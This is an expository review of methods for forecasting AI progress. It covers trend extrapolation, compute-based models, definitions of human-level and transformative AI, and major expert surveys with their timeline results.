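# Academic reviews of methods for forecasting AI progress

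## The two literatures and the basic kinds of forecast

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when. Most of the forecasts people argue about are timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, usually expressed as probabilities spread over many years. Governments and research funders want timelines because laws and research programmes take years to prepare.

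Two literatures cover AI forecasting. One belongs to technology forecasting, an academic field with its own journals and textbooks that treats AI as one technology among many. The other grew up around effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and appears mostly on research groups' websites and internet forums. Its best-known works estimate how much computing power advanced AI will need. The two literatures share authors, experts and sources, so the division between them is not strict.

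### Technology forecasting as a field

Technology forecasting developed in the United States after the Second World War, largely at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began as an air force project. Military planners had to choose weapons that would take many years to build, often with little data. For such cases, RAND's researchers created the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, wrote scenarios of possible wars and later, with Anthony Wiener, applied the same approach to society at large in *The Year 2000* (1967).

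Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, judge *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* to be the field's leading journal. Murray Turoff presented a version of Delphi for policy questions in its second volume, in 1970. *Futures* leans towards scenarios and long-run social change. The *International Journal of Forecasting* covers forecasts of every kind, including sales and elections, and its contributors care a good deal about measured accuracy. All three have published work on advanced AI, though not much, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues remark on the "dearth" of broad AI forecasting studies in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

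Forecasters divide their methods into statistical, judgmental and hybrid ones. To make a statistical forecast of battery prices, for example, a forecaster can fit a curve to twenty years of prices and extend it. For a judgmental forecast, she can ask thirty battery engineers when the price will halve and take the median answer. For a hybrid, she can show the engineers the fitted curve and let them adjust it where they know something that past prices do not reflect, such as a mine about to close.

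Trend extrapolation, which extends a curve fitted to past data, is the most common statistical technique. Others include econometric models and "tech mining", which counts papers and patents to see where research is growing. Judgmental methods include interviews, surveys, Delphi panels, prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes) and forecasting tournaments (where they compete for accuracy). Statistical methods suit more applications, but they need a measurable data series relevant to the question, which nobody has for many questions about AI.

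The boundaries between the classes are blurry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place scenario analysis outside both main classes in their text but list it among the judgmental methods in their results. They also classify expert adjustment of a forecast as judgmental, although the experts are often adjusting the output of a statistical model. The labels are useful mainly for asking where the information in a forecast came from.

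### A statistical forecast that came true

The standard example of a successful statistical forecast in AI concerns chess. Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale, on which only differences have meaning. For a player rated *d* points above an opponent, one common version of the system gives

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points therefore means an expected score of about 0.76 per game. World champions have stood near 2800 for decades. Programs that play rated opponents get ratings on the same scale.

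Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig used this method in the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the trend, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year under standard tournament time controls, according to *Historic trends in chess AI*, a page by AI Impacts, a nonprofit group that studies the pace of AI.

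In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) described a steady climb in computer chess ratings, from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average of roughly 46 points a year. At that pace, a forecaster who misjudges the human champion's rating by 100 points would get the date of the machine's victory wrong by about two years, which is a tolerable error. Moravec attributed the climb to a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

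Chess was a favorable case for forecasting because skill was measured by a single number, there were thirty years of data, and the target lay on the same scale as the data. The forecast also looked only two years ahead, and Deep Blue won its six-game match by a single point, which is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. One successful forecast is also not much of a track record. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves call the chess forecast an exception, and think earlier attempts may have failed because most of them tried to predict something much vaguer than a chess rating.

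### Why AI is harder to forecast than a single technology

Unlike a battery, which does one job, AI techniques are used in self-driving cars, synthetic video and personalised medicine, and the list keeps changing. Economists call a technology that alters many industries at once, such as electricity, a "general purpose technology". Biotechnology also fits that description, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that single branches of AI may each qualify. A forecaster must then either pick one branch, and learn little about the rest, or try to cover them all together. Most forecasts cover one branch, even though the field's broad objective is intelligence in general.

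There is no agreed unit for measuring AI abilities as a whole. Psychologists struggle to define and measure intelligence even in people, and their tests do not carry over to machines, although some researchers have tried to build a framework that would cover both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), discusses a stronger version of this concern. AI abilities are uneven, so a system may write expert code but fail at simple physical reasoning. Critics say that if this unevenness lasts, there is no single dimension to track and no accepted way to combine the separate abilities into one measure.

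The reply from Sarma and colleagues is fair up to a point. A machine that matches human experts at *every* task is a well-defined target, however uneven the progress towards it. But the definition does not help anyone judge how far away that target is. A system that beats people in 80 per cent of domains might be nearly there or very far off, depending on what is in the remaining 20 per cent. Chess forecasters did not have this problem, because they could measure the gap between a program and the champion in rating points.

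Forecasters also disagree about the end point. Some predict when a machine will be able to do human jobs, and others predict when AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The second date depends on how fast firms and governments adopt AI as well as on what it can do. Two people can therefore agree about every expected technical advance and still give dates decades apart.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that these difficulties may explain why the field's leading journal has published so little on AI as a whole. Much of the work on timelines was done elsewhere.

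### The effective-altruist research community

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took its name in the early 2010s. Many of its members came to believe that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. When they expect such AI to arrive affects what they do about it, because a funder who expects it in ten years will back different work from one who expects it in sixty. The research community around the movement includes forums such as LessWrong, groups such as AI Impacts and Epoch AI (which compiles data on trends in AI), and their funders. Many people who write there would not call themselves effective altruists. Sarma and colleagues found that the literature on forecasting human-level AI is highly influential, although it is published mostly on blogs,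 forums and prediction platforms, outside the indexed journals.

The largest funder of timeline work in this community is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It has given grants to forecasting groups, including AI Impacts and Epoch AI, and its own staff have written reports. These include Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on timelines, Joseph Carlsmith's study of the brain's computing power and Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI might improve. Several of the most-cited estimates therefore come from a small circle. That doesn't make them wrong, but Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters with shared networks and incentives can make correlated errors.

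Cotra's report is the best-known compute-centred model. "Compute" is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A modeller first estimates how much compute it would take to train the AI in question, often by analogy with the human brain. Call this requirement *R*. She then projects how much will be available to a leading developer in each year *t*:

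*A*(*t*) = spending × FLOP per dollar × gains from better algorithms.

In the simplest version of the model, the probability that advanced AI exists by year *t* equals the probability that *A*(*t*) is at least as large as *R*. Suppose that *R* is a thousand times what is available today and that *A* grows fourfold a year, near the low end of the growth rates that Sarma and colleagues report for the compute used to train leading models. Then *A* reaches *R* in five years. If *R* is a million times today's figure, it takes ten. But if growth drops to 50 per cent a year, even the thousandfold gap takes seventeen years to close. The date depends heavily on how long rapid growth lasts, and also on *R*, for which published estimates differ by many powers of ten. The model also assumes that enough compute would yield advanced AI.

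In the terms used for battery forecasts, this is a hybrid, because it projects hardware prices by ordinary trend extrapolation and estimates *R* largely by expert judgment. The compute-centred models differ from the journal literature in treating compute as the quantity that matters most.

### Four tests of being "outside"

A piece of forecasting can be "outside" the effective-altruist research community in where it was published, which methods it uses, who wrote it or answered its questions, or who funded it. Cotra's report is inside on all four criteria, since she wrote it at Open Philanthropy, posted the draft on LessWrong and built it around compute. Few of the other works are entirely inside or entirely outside.

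*Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda based on a Delphi study, shows how the line between the two literatures can blur. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published it in 2021, and its five authors listed university affiliations. Its venue and method place it clearly outside the effective altruism literature. Yet the authors thank the AI Safety Research Program and cite LessWrong posts and Open Philanthropy studies, and Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked at Epoch AI, commented on drafts. Their panel consisted of five academics, four people from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government. All were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many had ties to effective altruism.

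Classifying the large surveys of AI researchers by who wrote them gives a different result from classifying them by who answered them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the surveys, so the organisers and part of the funding come from inside the community. The respondents, however, were people who had published AI papers in general, and two of the surveys appeared in an ordinary academic journal, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

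The RAND review is even harder to place. Sarma and colleagues work at RAND, where much of technology forecasting began, and they review surveys and prediction markets as well as compute-centred models. RAND's own income and philanthropic donors funded the work, and RAND says the donors have no influence over the findings. The review thanks Cotra for her comments and also thanks Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. RAND put the text through its own quality review, which is a real check but differs from a journal's.

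A work counts as "outside" here if it appeared in an academic journal or came from an established research institution, and if it uses or reviews general methods of technology forecasting rather than relying on its own compute-centred model. Readers can usually verify both the venue and the method from the work itself. Funding is harder to check because it is often only partly disclosed, and a strict test of authorship would leave very little work to include because the pool of experts is so small. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found only 32 experts to invite to their panel.

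A drawback of this choice is that a work can pass both tests and still draw on the same people, funding and data as the compute-centred reports. If a journal article and an Open Philanthropy report forecast similar dates, and both rely on Grace's surveys, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams.

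## What is being forecast: definitions of advanced AI

Two forecasts can be compared only if they concern the same event, and forecasters of advanced AI have used at least half a dozen different events. Most are defined by what machines must be able to do and how well. Transformative AI is an exception, defined by its effects on society.

### Thresholds of ability

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines it as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They chose a new term because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would have linked the questionnaire to particular camps. One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was, and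 Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have explained "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions that most working people have. A machine that could replace actuaries, archivists and hundreds of other small professions, but could not drive, nurse or wait tables, might meet the definition on the first reading but not the second.

Katja Grace's surveys kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They pointed out that surveys with weaker definitions should, other things being equal, give earlier dates. Survey results don't always follow this pattern. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, built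 on Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition, but his AI experts gave a median of 2061, slightly later than the 2057 from Grace's respondents. The two samples differed, so the four-year gap means little, but the weaker definition should have produced a clearly earlier date.

Grace's team also asked some respondents about "full automation of labour", the point at which, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. Both questions are about what is possible. In the 2023 questionnaire, the team told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

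"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no fixed meaning. Sarma and colleagues use it mainly for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. They also list other definitions. Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who build timeline models, compare machines with the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare them with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as memory and reasoning, and score GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. Other researchers reserve the term for systems that set and pursue their own goals, which the economic definition does not require.

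| Target | What machines must be able to do | Compared with | Must they also be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human | No |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes |
| AGI, Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work | Human level | No |

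### Transformative AI and its levels

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition includes systems that change the world without resembling a human mind. Some later definitions are looser and others stricter. In 2018, the political scientist Allan Dafoe required only that AI could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, sets the threshold at replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, uses a much stricter threshold, requiring machines to do nearly all work at competitive cost. According to the essay, however, lesser forms of AGI may well exist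 by 2043, and the transformative kind is rather likely by 2100.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to bring order to this by dividing transformative AI into levels. *Futures* published the article in 2022. They start from what all transformative change has in common, which they take to be practical irreversibility: no motivated group could undo the change, whatever will, knowledge and resources it had at the time. Beyond that, changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and in what the authors call extremity (how large they are). This gives three levels:

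- Narrowly transformative AI could lead to practically irreversible change mainly in one domain or sector, such as warfare or education. The historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- Transformative AI could lead to such change across most important aspects of life and society. A pervasive rise in economic productivity would be one key sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI meets the test for transformative AI and could also bring "radical changes to the metrics used to measure human progress and well-being", or reverse social trends that had seemed irreversible. The parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

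Electricity and the internal combustion engine belong on the middle level. Electricity changed homes, factories and communication, and trying to remove it now would probably kill many people by disrupting health care and trade. Neither technology is radical, because neither alone changed the long-run trends in human welfare as the industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world economic output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, and the slope of both lines changes sharply only once, during the industrial revolution.

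Language models are harder to classify. In the 2021 revision of their article, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested larger language models as one plausible route to the middle level, perhaps within a decade. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of a strategy game about AI, treats the generative AI of 2024 as the beginning of transformative AI. The strongest evidence of change since then comes from software. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code the company was merging. However, this is the company's own figure, and it describes the kind of workplace best suited to the technology. Present language models arguably qualify for the middle level already if potential is enough, but if they are judged by their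 effects, as electricity is, they look narrowly transformative at most, because a leap in one industry is not a pervasive rise in productivity.

That ambiguity comes from the definitions, which all refer to AI with the "potential" to change society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose the word because nobody can know in advance what a system will do to society. It is awkward for forecasters because they can't date when a system gains that potential, and the productivity test, which can be dated, may not be met until decades after the technology arrives.

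The other boundaries are also loose. The authors don't specify how many aspects of life count as "most", or how sharply a measure of welfare must change. The irreversibility requirement is weaker than it sounds, because they give the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a locked-in technology. They also focus on cases where breadth and extremity increase together, so it is unclear how to classify a narrow but extreme change, such as AI surveillance that made a dictatorship permanent. They acknowledge, however, that the effects of such surveillance could spread far beyond a single domain.

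It is also unclear whether a single technology can be radical. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* lists the steam engine and farming as examples of technologies that were. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are less consistent. They credit steam with starting the industrial revolution, but also say that scholars disagree about its importance and that clusters of technologies seem to have been responsible. They suggest AI may be such a cluster.

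### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Loose wording matters because the choice of definition can change forecast dates by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023, asking one random group about HLMI and another about full automation of labour. The HLMI group's combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047, and the other group's reached it in 2116. Reviewers often call these dates medians, but each is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves crosses 50 per cent.

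Logically, the dates are the wrong way round. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation better and more cheaply. So for any year *t*,

P(full automation of labour is possible by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

The two groups' answers imply the opposite. The questions were assigned at random, so a gap this large probably comes from the questions and how people read them rather than from differences between the people.

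Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the other group may have allowed for wars or collapses. That group had also just estimated dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make full automation harder to believe in than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned "occupations", or answered about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction not to. Asking the HLMI question after the same questions about occupations would help to separate these explanations.

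Some of the 69-year gap probably comes from the shape of the curves, which can turn a fairly modest difference in belief into a large difference in dates. At the 10 per cent mark the two forecasts are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. Averaged curves tend to flatten later, because some respondents expect the event very far in the future or never. Where a curve rises by half a percentage point a year, a probability ten points lower delays the date by twenty years.

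The gap, which is still unexplained, was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the dates in the latest survey were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years. The researchers ran that survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

This makes any average across studies hard to interpret. The midpoint of 2047 and 2116 is about 2081, a date that neither group gave. In an average of four studies, replacing one HLMI date with the full-automation date from the same survey moves the result by 17 years, even though the underlying forecasts are unchanged. Leaving one question out is not neutral either. AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in several ways to reduce the noise from unknown framing effects, but its headline date in 2022 came from the HLMI question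 alone. Its announcement, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), called this omission biased.

Reviewers also mix up the forecasting targets. At one point, Sarma and colleagues apply Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to results from Grace's much harder question. They also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which respondents to the questionnaire were told to disregard. A reader who relies on that description will mistake the 69 years for an estimate of how long adoption takes.

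### Capability, deployment and social effect

Adoption takes time, and a forecast has to make clear whether it includes that time. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once a single system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability. Social transformation begins when the capability measurably affects areas such as productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale. HLMI and full automation of labour belong to the first stage, and transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense belongs to the last.

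An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. A company might build a system in 2030 that can do most valuable work, and other firms might then need fifteen years to get approval for it, learn to trust it and reorganise around it. That would be faster than electricity, which brought productivity gains across American manufacturing only two to four decades after it was first adopted there. Sarma and colleagues caution that such delays may not apply to AI. Software spreads through the internet, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system could help with its own introduction.

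Distinguishing the stages does not resolve every dispute, and some people seem to disagree mainly about the later ones. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, in which economists forecast slow effects from very strong capability. Even in a scenario where AI could do years of research in days by 2030, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall only from about 61.9 to 59.3 per cent.

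*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic's staff and found that they disagreed about capability itself. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. The two groups linked automation of their own jobs to wider unemployment in much the same way. Anthropic published the study and its staff are hardly typical, but the gap in expected ability cannot be explained by distinguishing what AI can do from how widely it is adopted.

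### What makes a target usable

Dafoe set out criteria for good forecasting targets in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). In substance, they are:

- The target should point to something that matters, such as an important economic or military ability, or a key technical step.
- It should be accurate. If *E* is the important event and *Y* means that AI has reached the target, then P(*Y* | *E*) and P(not *Y* | not *E*) should both be close to 1. A target that developers can reach by a trick fails this test.
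- It should be clear and publicly observable, so that judges will agree on whether it has happened.
- It should be likely enough in the near term for forecasters to learn from the result.
- Skill at forecasting it over short periods should say something about skill over long ones.
- A set of targets should be as informative as possible when taken together.

HLMI does well on importance but badly on most of the other criteria. It may be decades away, and nobody has said who would certify that machines can do "every task". The instruction to think of feasibility removes one ambiguity but makes certification harder, because a machine that someone *could* build leaves no public trace until someone builds it. Prediction platforms need questions that a judge can settle, so they write narrower ones, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes their AGI dates earlier than those from surveys.

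### Uneven abilities and the last task

One objection to these definitions is that AI's abilities are uneven, so there is no single threshold to forecast. This objection is strongest against definitions that contain the word "most", because whether AI meets them depends on which tasks are on the list and how much each one counts. A threshold of "all tasks" is still coherent, because weighting the tasks differently doesn't change whether machines can do all of them.

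HLMI in Grace's sense also arrives only when machines outperform people at the last remaining task, while "most tasks" arrives somewhere near the median year for all tasks. The more uneven the progress across tasks, the further apart those years are. Respondents in *Forecasting Transformative AI* gave an even chance that AI could automate 90 per cent of human tasks within 25 years, and 99 per cent within 50. On those figures, going from 90 to 99 per cent takes as long as reaching 90 per cent, and the tasks that cause the delay need not be important.

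Some evidence suggests that progress is smoother than the objection implies, at least for written work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 per cent in mid-2024 to above 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues found little sign of abrupt jumps confined to narrow sets of tasks. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most text-based tasks by 2030. Forecasters can extrapolate this trend to predict when AI will do "most written work". It is much less useful for predicting when AI will do "every task", because the study left out physical work and required only minimally sufficient quality, whereas Grace requires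 machines to do better than human workers.

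## Surveys of AI experts in academic journals

Surveying experts is the oldest method of forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series at University College London, and most of them thought human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years. In their review of the field for *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee counted eleven more surveys between 2006 and early 2019, only four of which had appeared in academic outlets.

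### The first journal surveys

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference when human-level AI would arrive, and published the results in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2011. Most expected it within the coming decades. Baum and his co-authors then emailed follow-up questions about the effects of AGI, and 18 people replied. That response rate is good, but everyone in the sample had chosen to attend a conference about building AGI, so it probably underrepresents people who think AGI is unachievable.

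Müller and Bostrom recruited more widely and got 170 replies. They wrote to the hundred most-cited AI authors, the members of the Greek AI association, and participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two AGI events. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 50 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of existing, or answered "never". The median answers were around 2040 to 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. More than 40 per cent of the replies came from the two AGI events, whose participants gave the earliest dates.

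Toby Walsh's survey was mainly about which occupations computers might take over, with a single question on HLMI. He received 200 replies from authors at AI conferences, 101 from roboticists, and 548 from people reading an online article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists, and 2039 among the readers. This gap is weak evidence that expertise makes people cautious, because people who had just read about Libratus were hardly a neutral sample of the public.

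### Counting paid tasks

For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked how much of people's paid work could be done by machines, which avoided the idea of human-level AI. A later version, recast as a study of extreme labour displacement, appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2020.

The researchers recruited attendees at random at three conferences in the summer of 2018. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) were large general meetings held back to back in Stockholm. The third, in Prague, was a joint conference on human-level AI (HLAI) that included the annual AGI conference. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 164 completed the questionnaire. The researchers excluded seven who worked in fields such as sales and journalism, leaving 157 experts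 for the statistical analysis.

The questionnaire defined human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". By this measure, AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing any lawyers. Respondents first estimated the share of tasks that AI could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5 per cent at the time, 40 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. Individual answers covered the whole possible range, and the authors thought the answers had minimal value for quantitative forecasting. Part of the spread may come from the definition, which doesn't specify how to weight each task.

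Respondents then considered five scenarios. In the "narrow" ones, many separate AI systems together do a given share of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. In the "broad" ones, a single algorithm can do that share. The terms "transformative AI" and "AGI" did not appear. For each scenario, respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. These are the median answers, in years from 2018:

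| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Requiring a single system adds seven and a half years to the forecast at the 90 per cent level but nothing at the 99 per cent level. Perhaps respondents thought machines would have to be general to do the last few tasks.

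The answers are not fully consistent. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60 per cent of tasks in ten years, but gave only an even chance that it would reach 50 per cent by then. Someone whose central estimate is 60 per cent should think the chance of passing 50 per cent is better than even. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months, and the respondents' pooled forecast gave more than a 75 per cent chance that this would continue for ten years. That would be about a twenty billionfold increase, which probably few respondents had worked out.

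The survey included four questions about the near future to test how well respondents could forecast, such as whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019 and whether OpenAI's program would beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. Most of these questions had no answer yet when the authors wrote, so they used a cruder test, flagging anyone who had given a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Of the 157 experts, 41 had done so at least once. Adding this flag to the analysis produced no conclusive results.

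### How much the choice of conference matters

The most useful result of the 2018 survey for readers of other surveys is the difference between the conferences. A regression on the logarithm of each person's 50 per cent date, controlling for occupation, region and gender, showed that people at the HLAI conference gave clearly earlier dates in all four scenarios at 90 per cent of tasks or above. If the logarithms are natural, which is the default in the software used, their forecasts were about half as long as those of comparable people at the other two conferences. For a single system doing 99 per cent of tasks, an HLAI attendee would say about 28 years if a similar ICML attendee would say 60. HLAI attendees were also more certain, as the gap between their 10 and 90 per cent dates was roughly half as wide.

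For the easiest scenario, half of all tasks, the difference in dates was smaller and could more easily be chance (p = 0.06).

The questionnaire was almost identical at each venue and the fieldwork took place within two months, so wording and news can explain little of the difference between the groups' forecasts. The difference shows how much forecasts can depend on where respondents are recruited. Baum's sample came entirely from an AGI conference and Müller and Bostrom's came largely from AGI events, so both probably gave earlier dates than a sample of ordinary machine-learning researchers would have.

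People at AGI conferences may believe AGI is near because they have thought about it longer, or they may attend because they already believed it. The survey's results do not show which explanation is right. Conference, occupation, region and gender together explained only 6 to 16 per cent of the variation in answers, so most of the disagreement was between people with the same kind of background.

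A smaller problem is that the published completion rates by conference (37.5 per cent for ICML and IJCAI, 50.6 per cent for HLAI) do not match the published counts, which give 42 and 37.5 per cent respectively. The error does not affect the regression, but it matters for judging whether enthusiasts were more likely to respond.

The paper names no funder. Gruetzemacher worked on it while visiting the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and he and his co-authors thank Baum, Miles Brundage and Baobao Zhang, among others. The team was therefore in close contact with the effective-altruist research community, though the survey came from a business school and appeared in a technology forecasting journal.

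### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's group, which has had grants from Open Philanthropy, has asked nearly the same questions in every round since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The surveys invite published AI researchers of every kind, which avoids the problem of recruiting at AGI conferences, and repeating the questions lets readers compare answers over time.

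| Survey taken in | Respondents | Year in which HLMI reaches a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date moved 19 years earlier over eight years, mostly after 2022. The survey rounds are not fully comparable, because Grace's team invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and from six venues later. This change cannot explain the latest drop of five years, since the last two rounds both used the six venues.

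*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in September 2026, presents the latest round, conducted in December 2024. It is described as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but AI Impacts' own list gives 2,778 respondents for the year before. Portfolio reports that the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, then removed people they had invited by mistake. Because the answers were 21 months old on publication, the forecast of 2042 may not reflect what researchers believe now.

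### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and has also received money from Open Philanthropy, launched a standing panel in June 2025. It asks the same group new questions each month. This removes much of the noise from drawing a new sample each time, but makes the institute's choice of members more important. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters mainly as people who finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They were chosen for their record on questions about world politics rather than for knowledge of AI.

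The latest dates for AGI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from April and May 2026. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the date of that agreement at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

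These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they are less close to AI Impacts' 2042 than they look. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. This estimate is rough because the medians come from different people, but the unconditional date for an even chance must be well after 2050.

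The panel's averages also hide large disagreements. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert has so far been too cautious about at least one coding benchmark.

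### Surveys from outside the network

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society in America, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. About 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question was about methods and did not mention a date, though commentators often cite the figure as evidence against short timelines. A researcher who expects somebody to invent a better method in the 2030s can agree with the 76 per cent and still give 2042 as an answer in the Grace survey.

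In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers both kinds of question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22 per cent thought it already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 19 per cent in three to five years. The median answer is therefore around 2030, a decade or more before the dates from the bigger surveys. This definition is easier to meet than that of HLMI because it leaves out physical work and cost, and the answers are nearly two years more recent.

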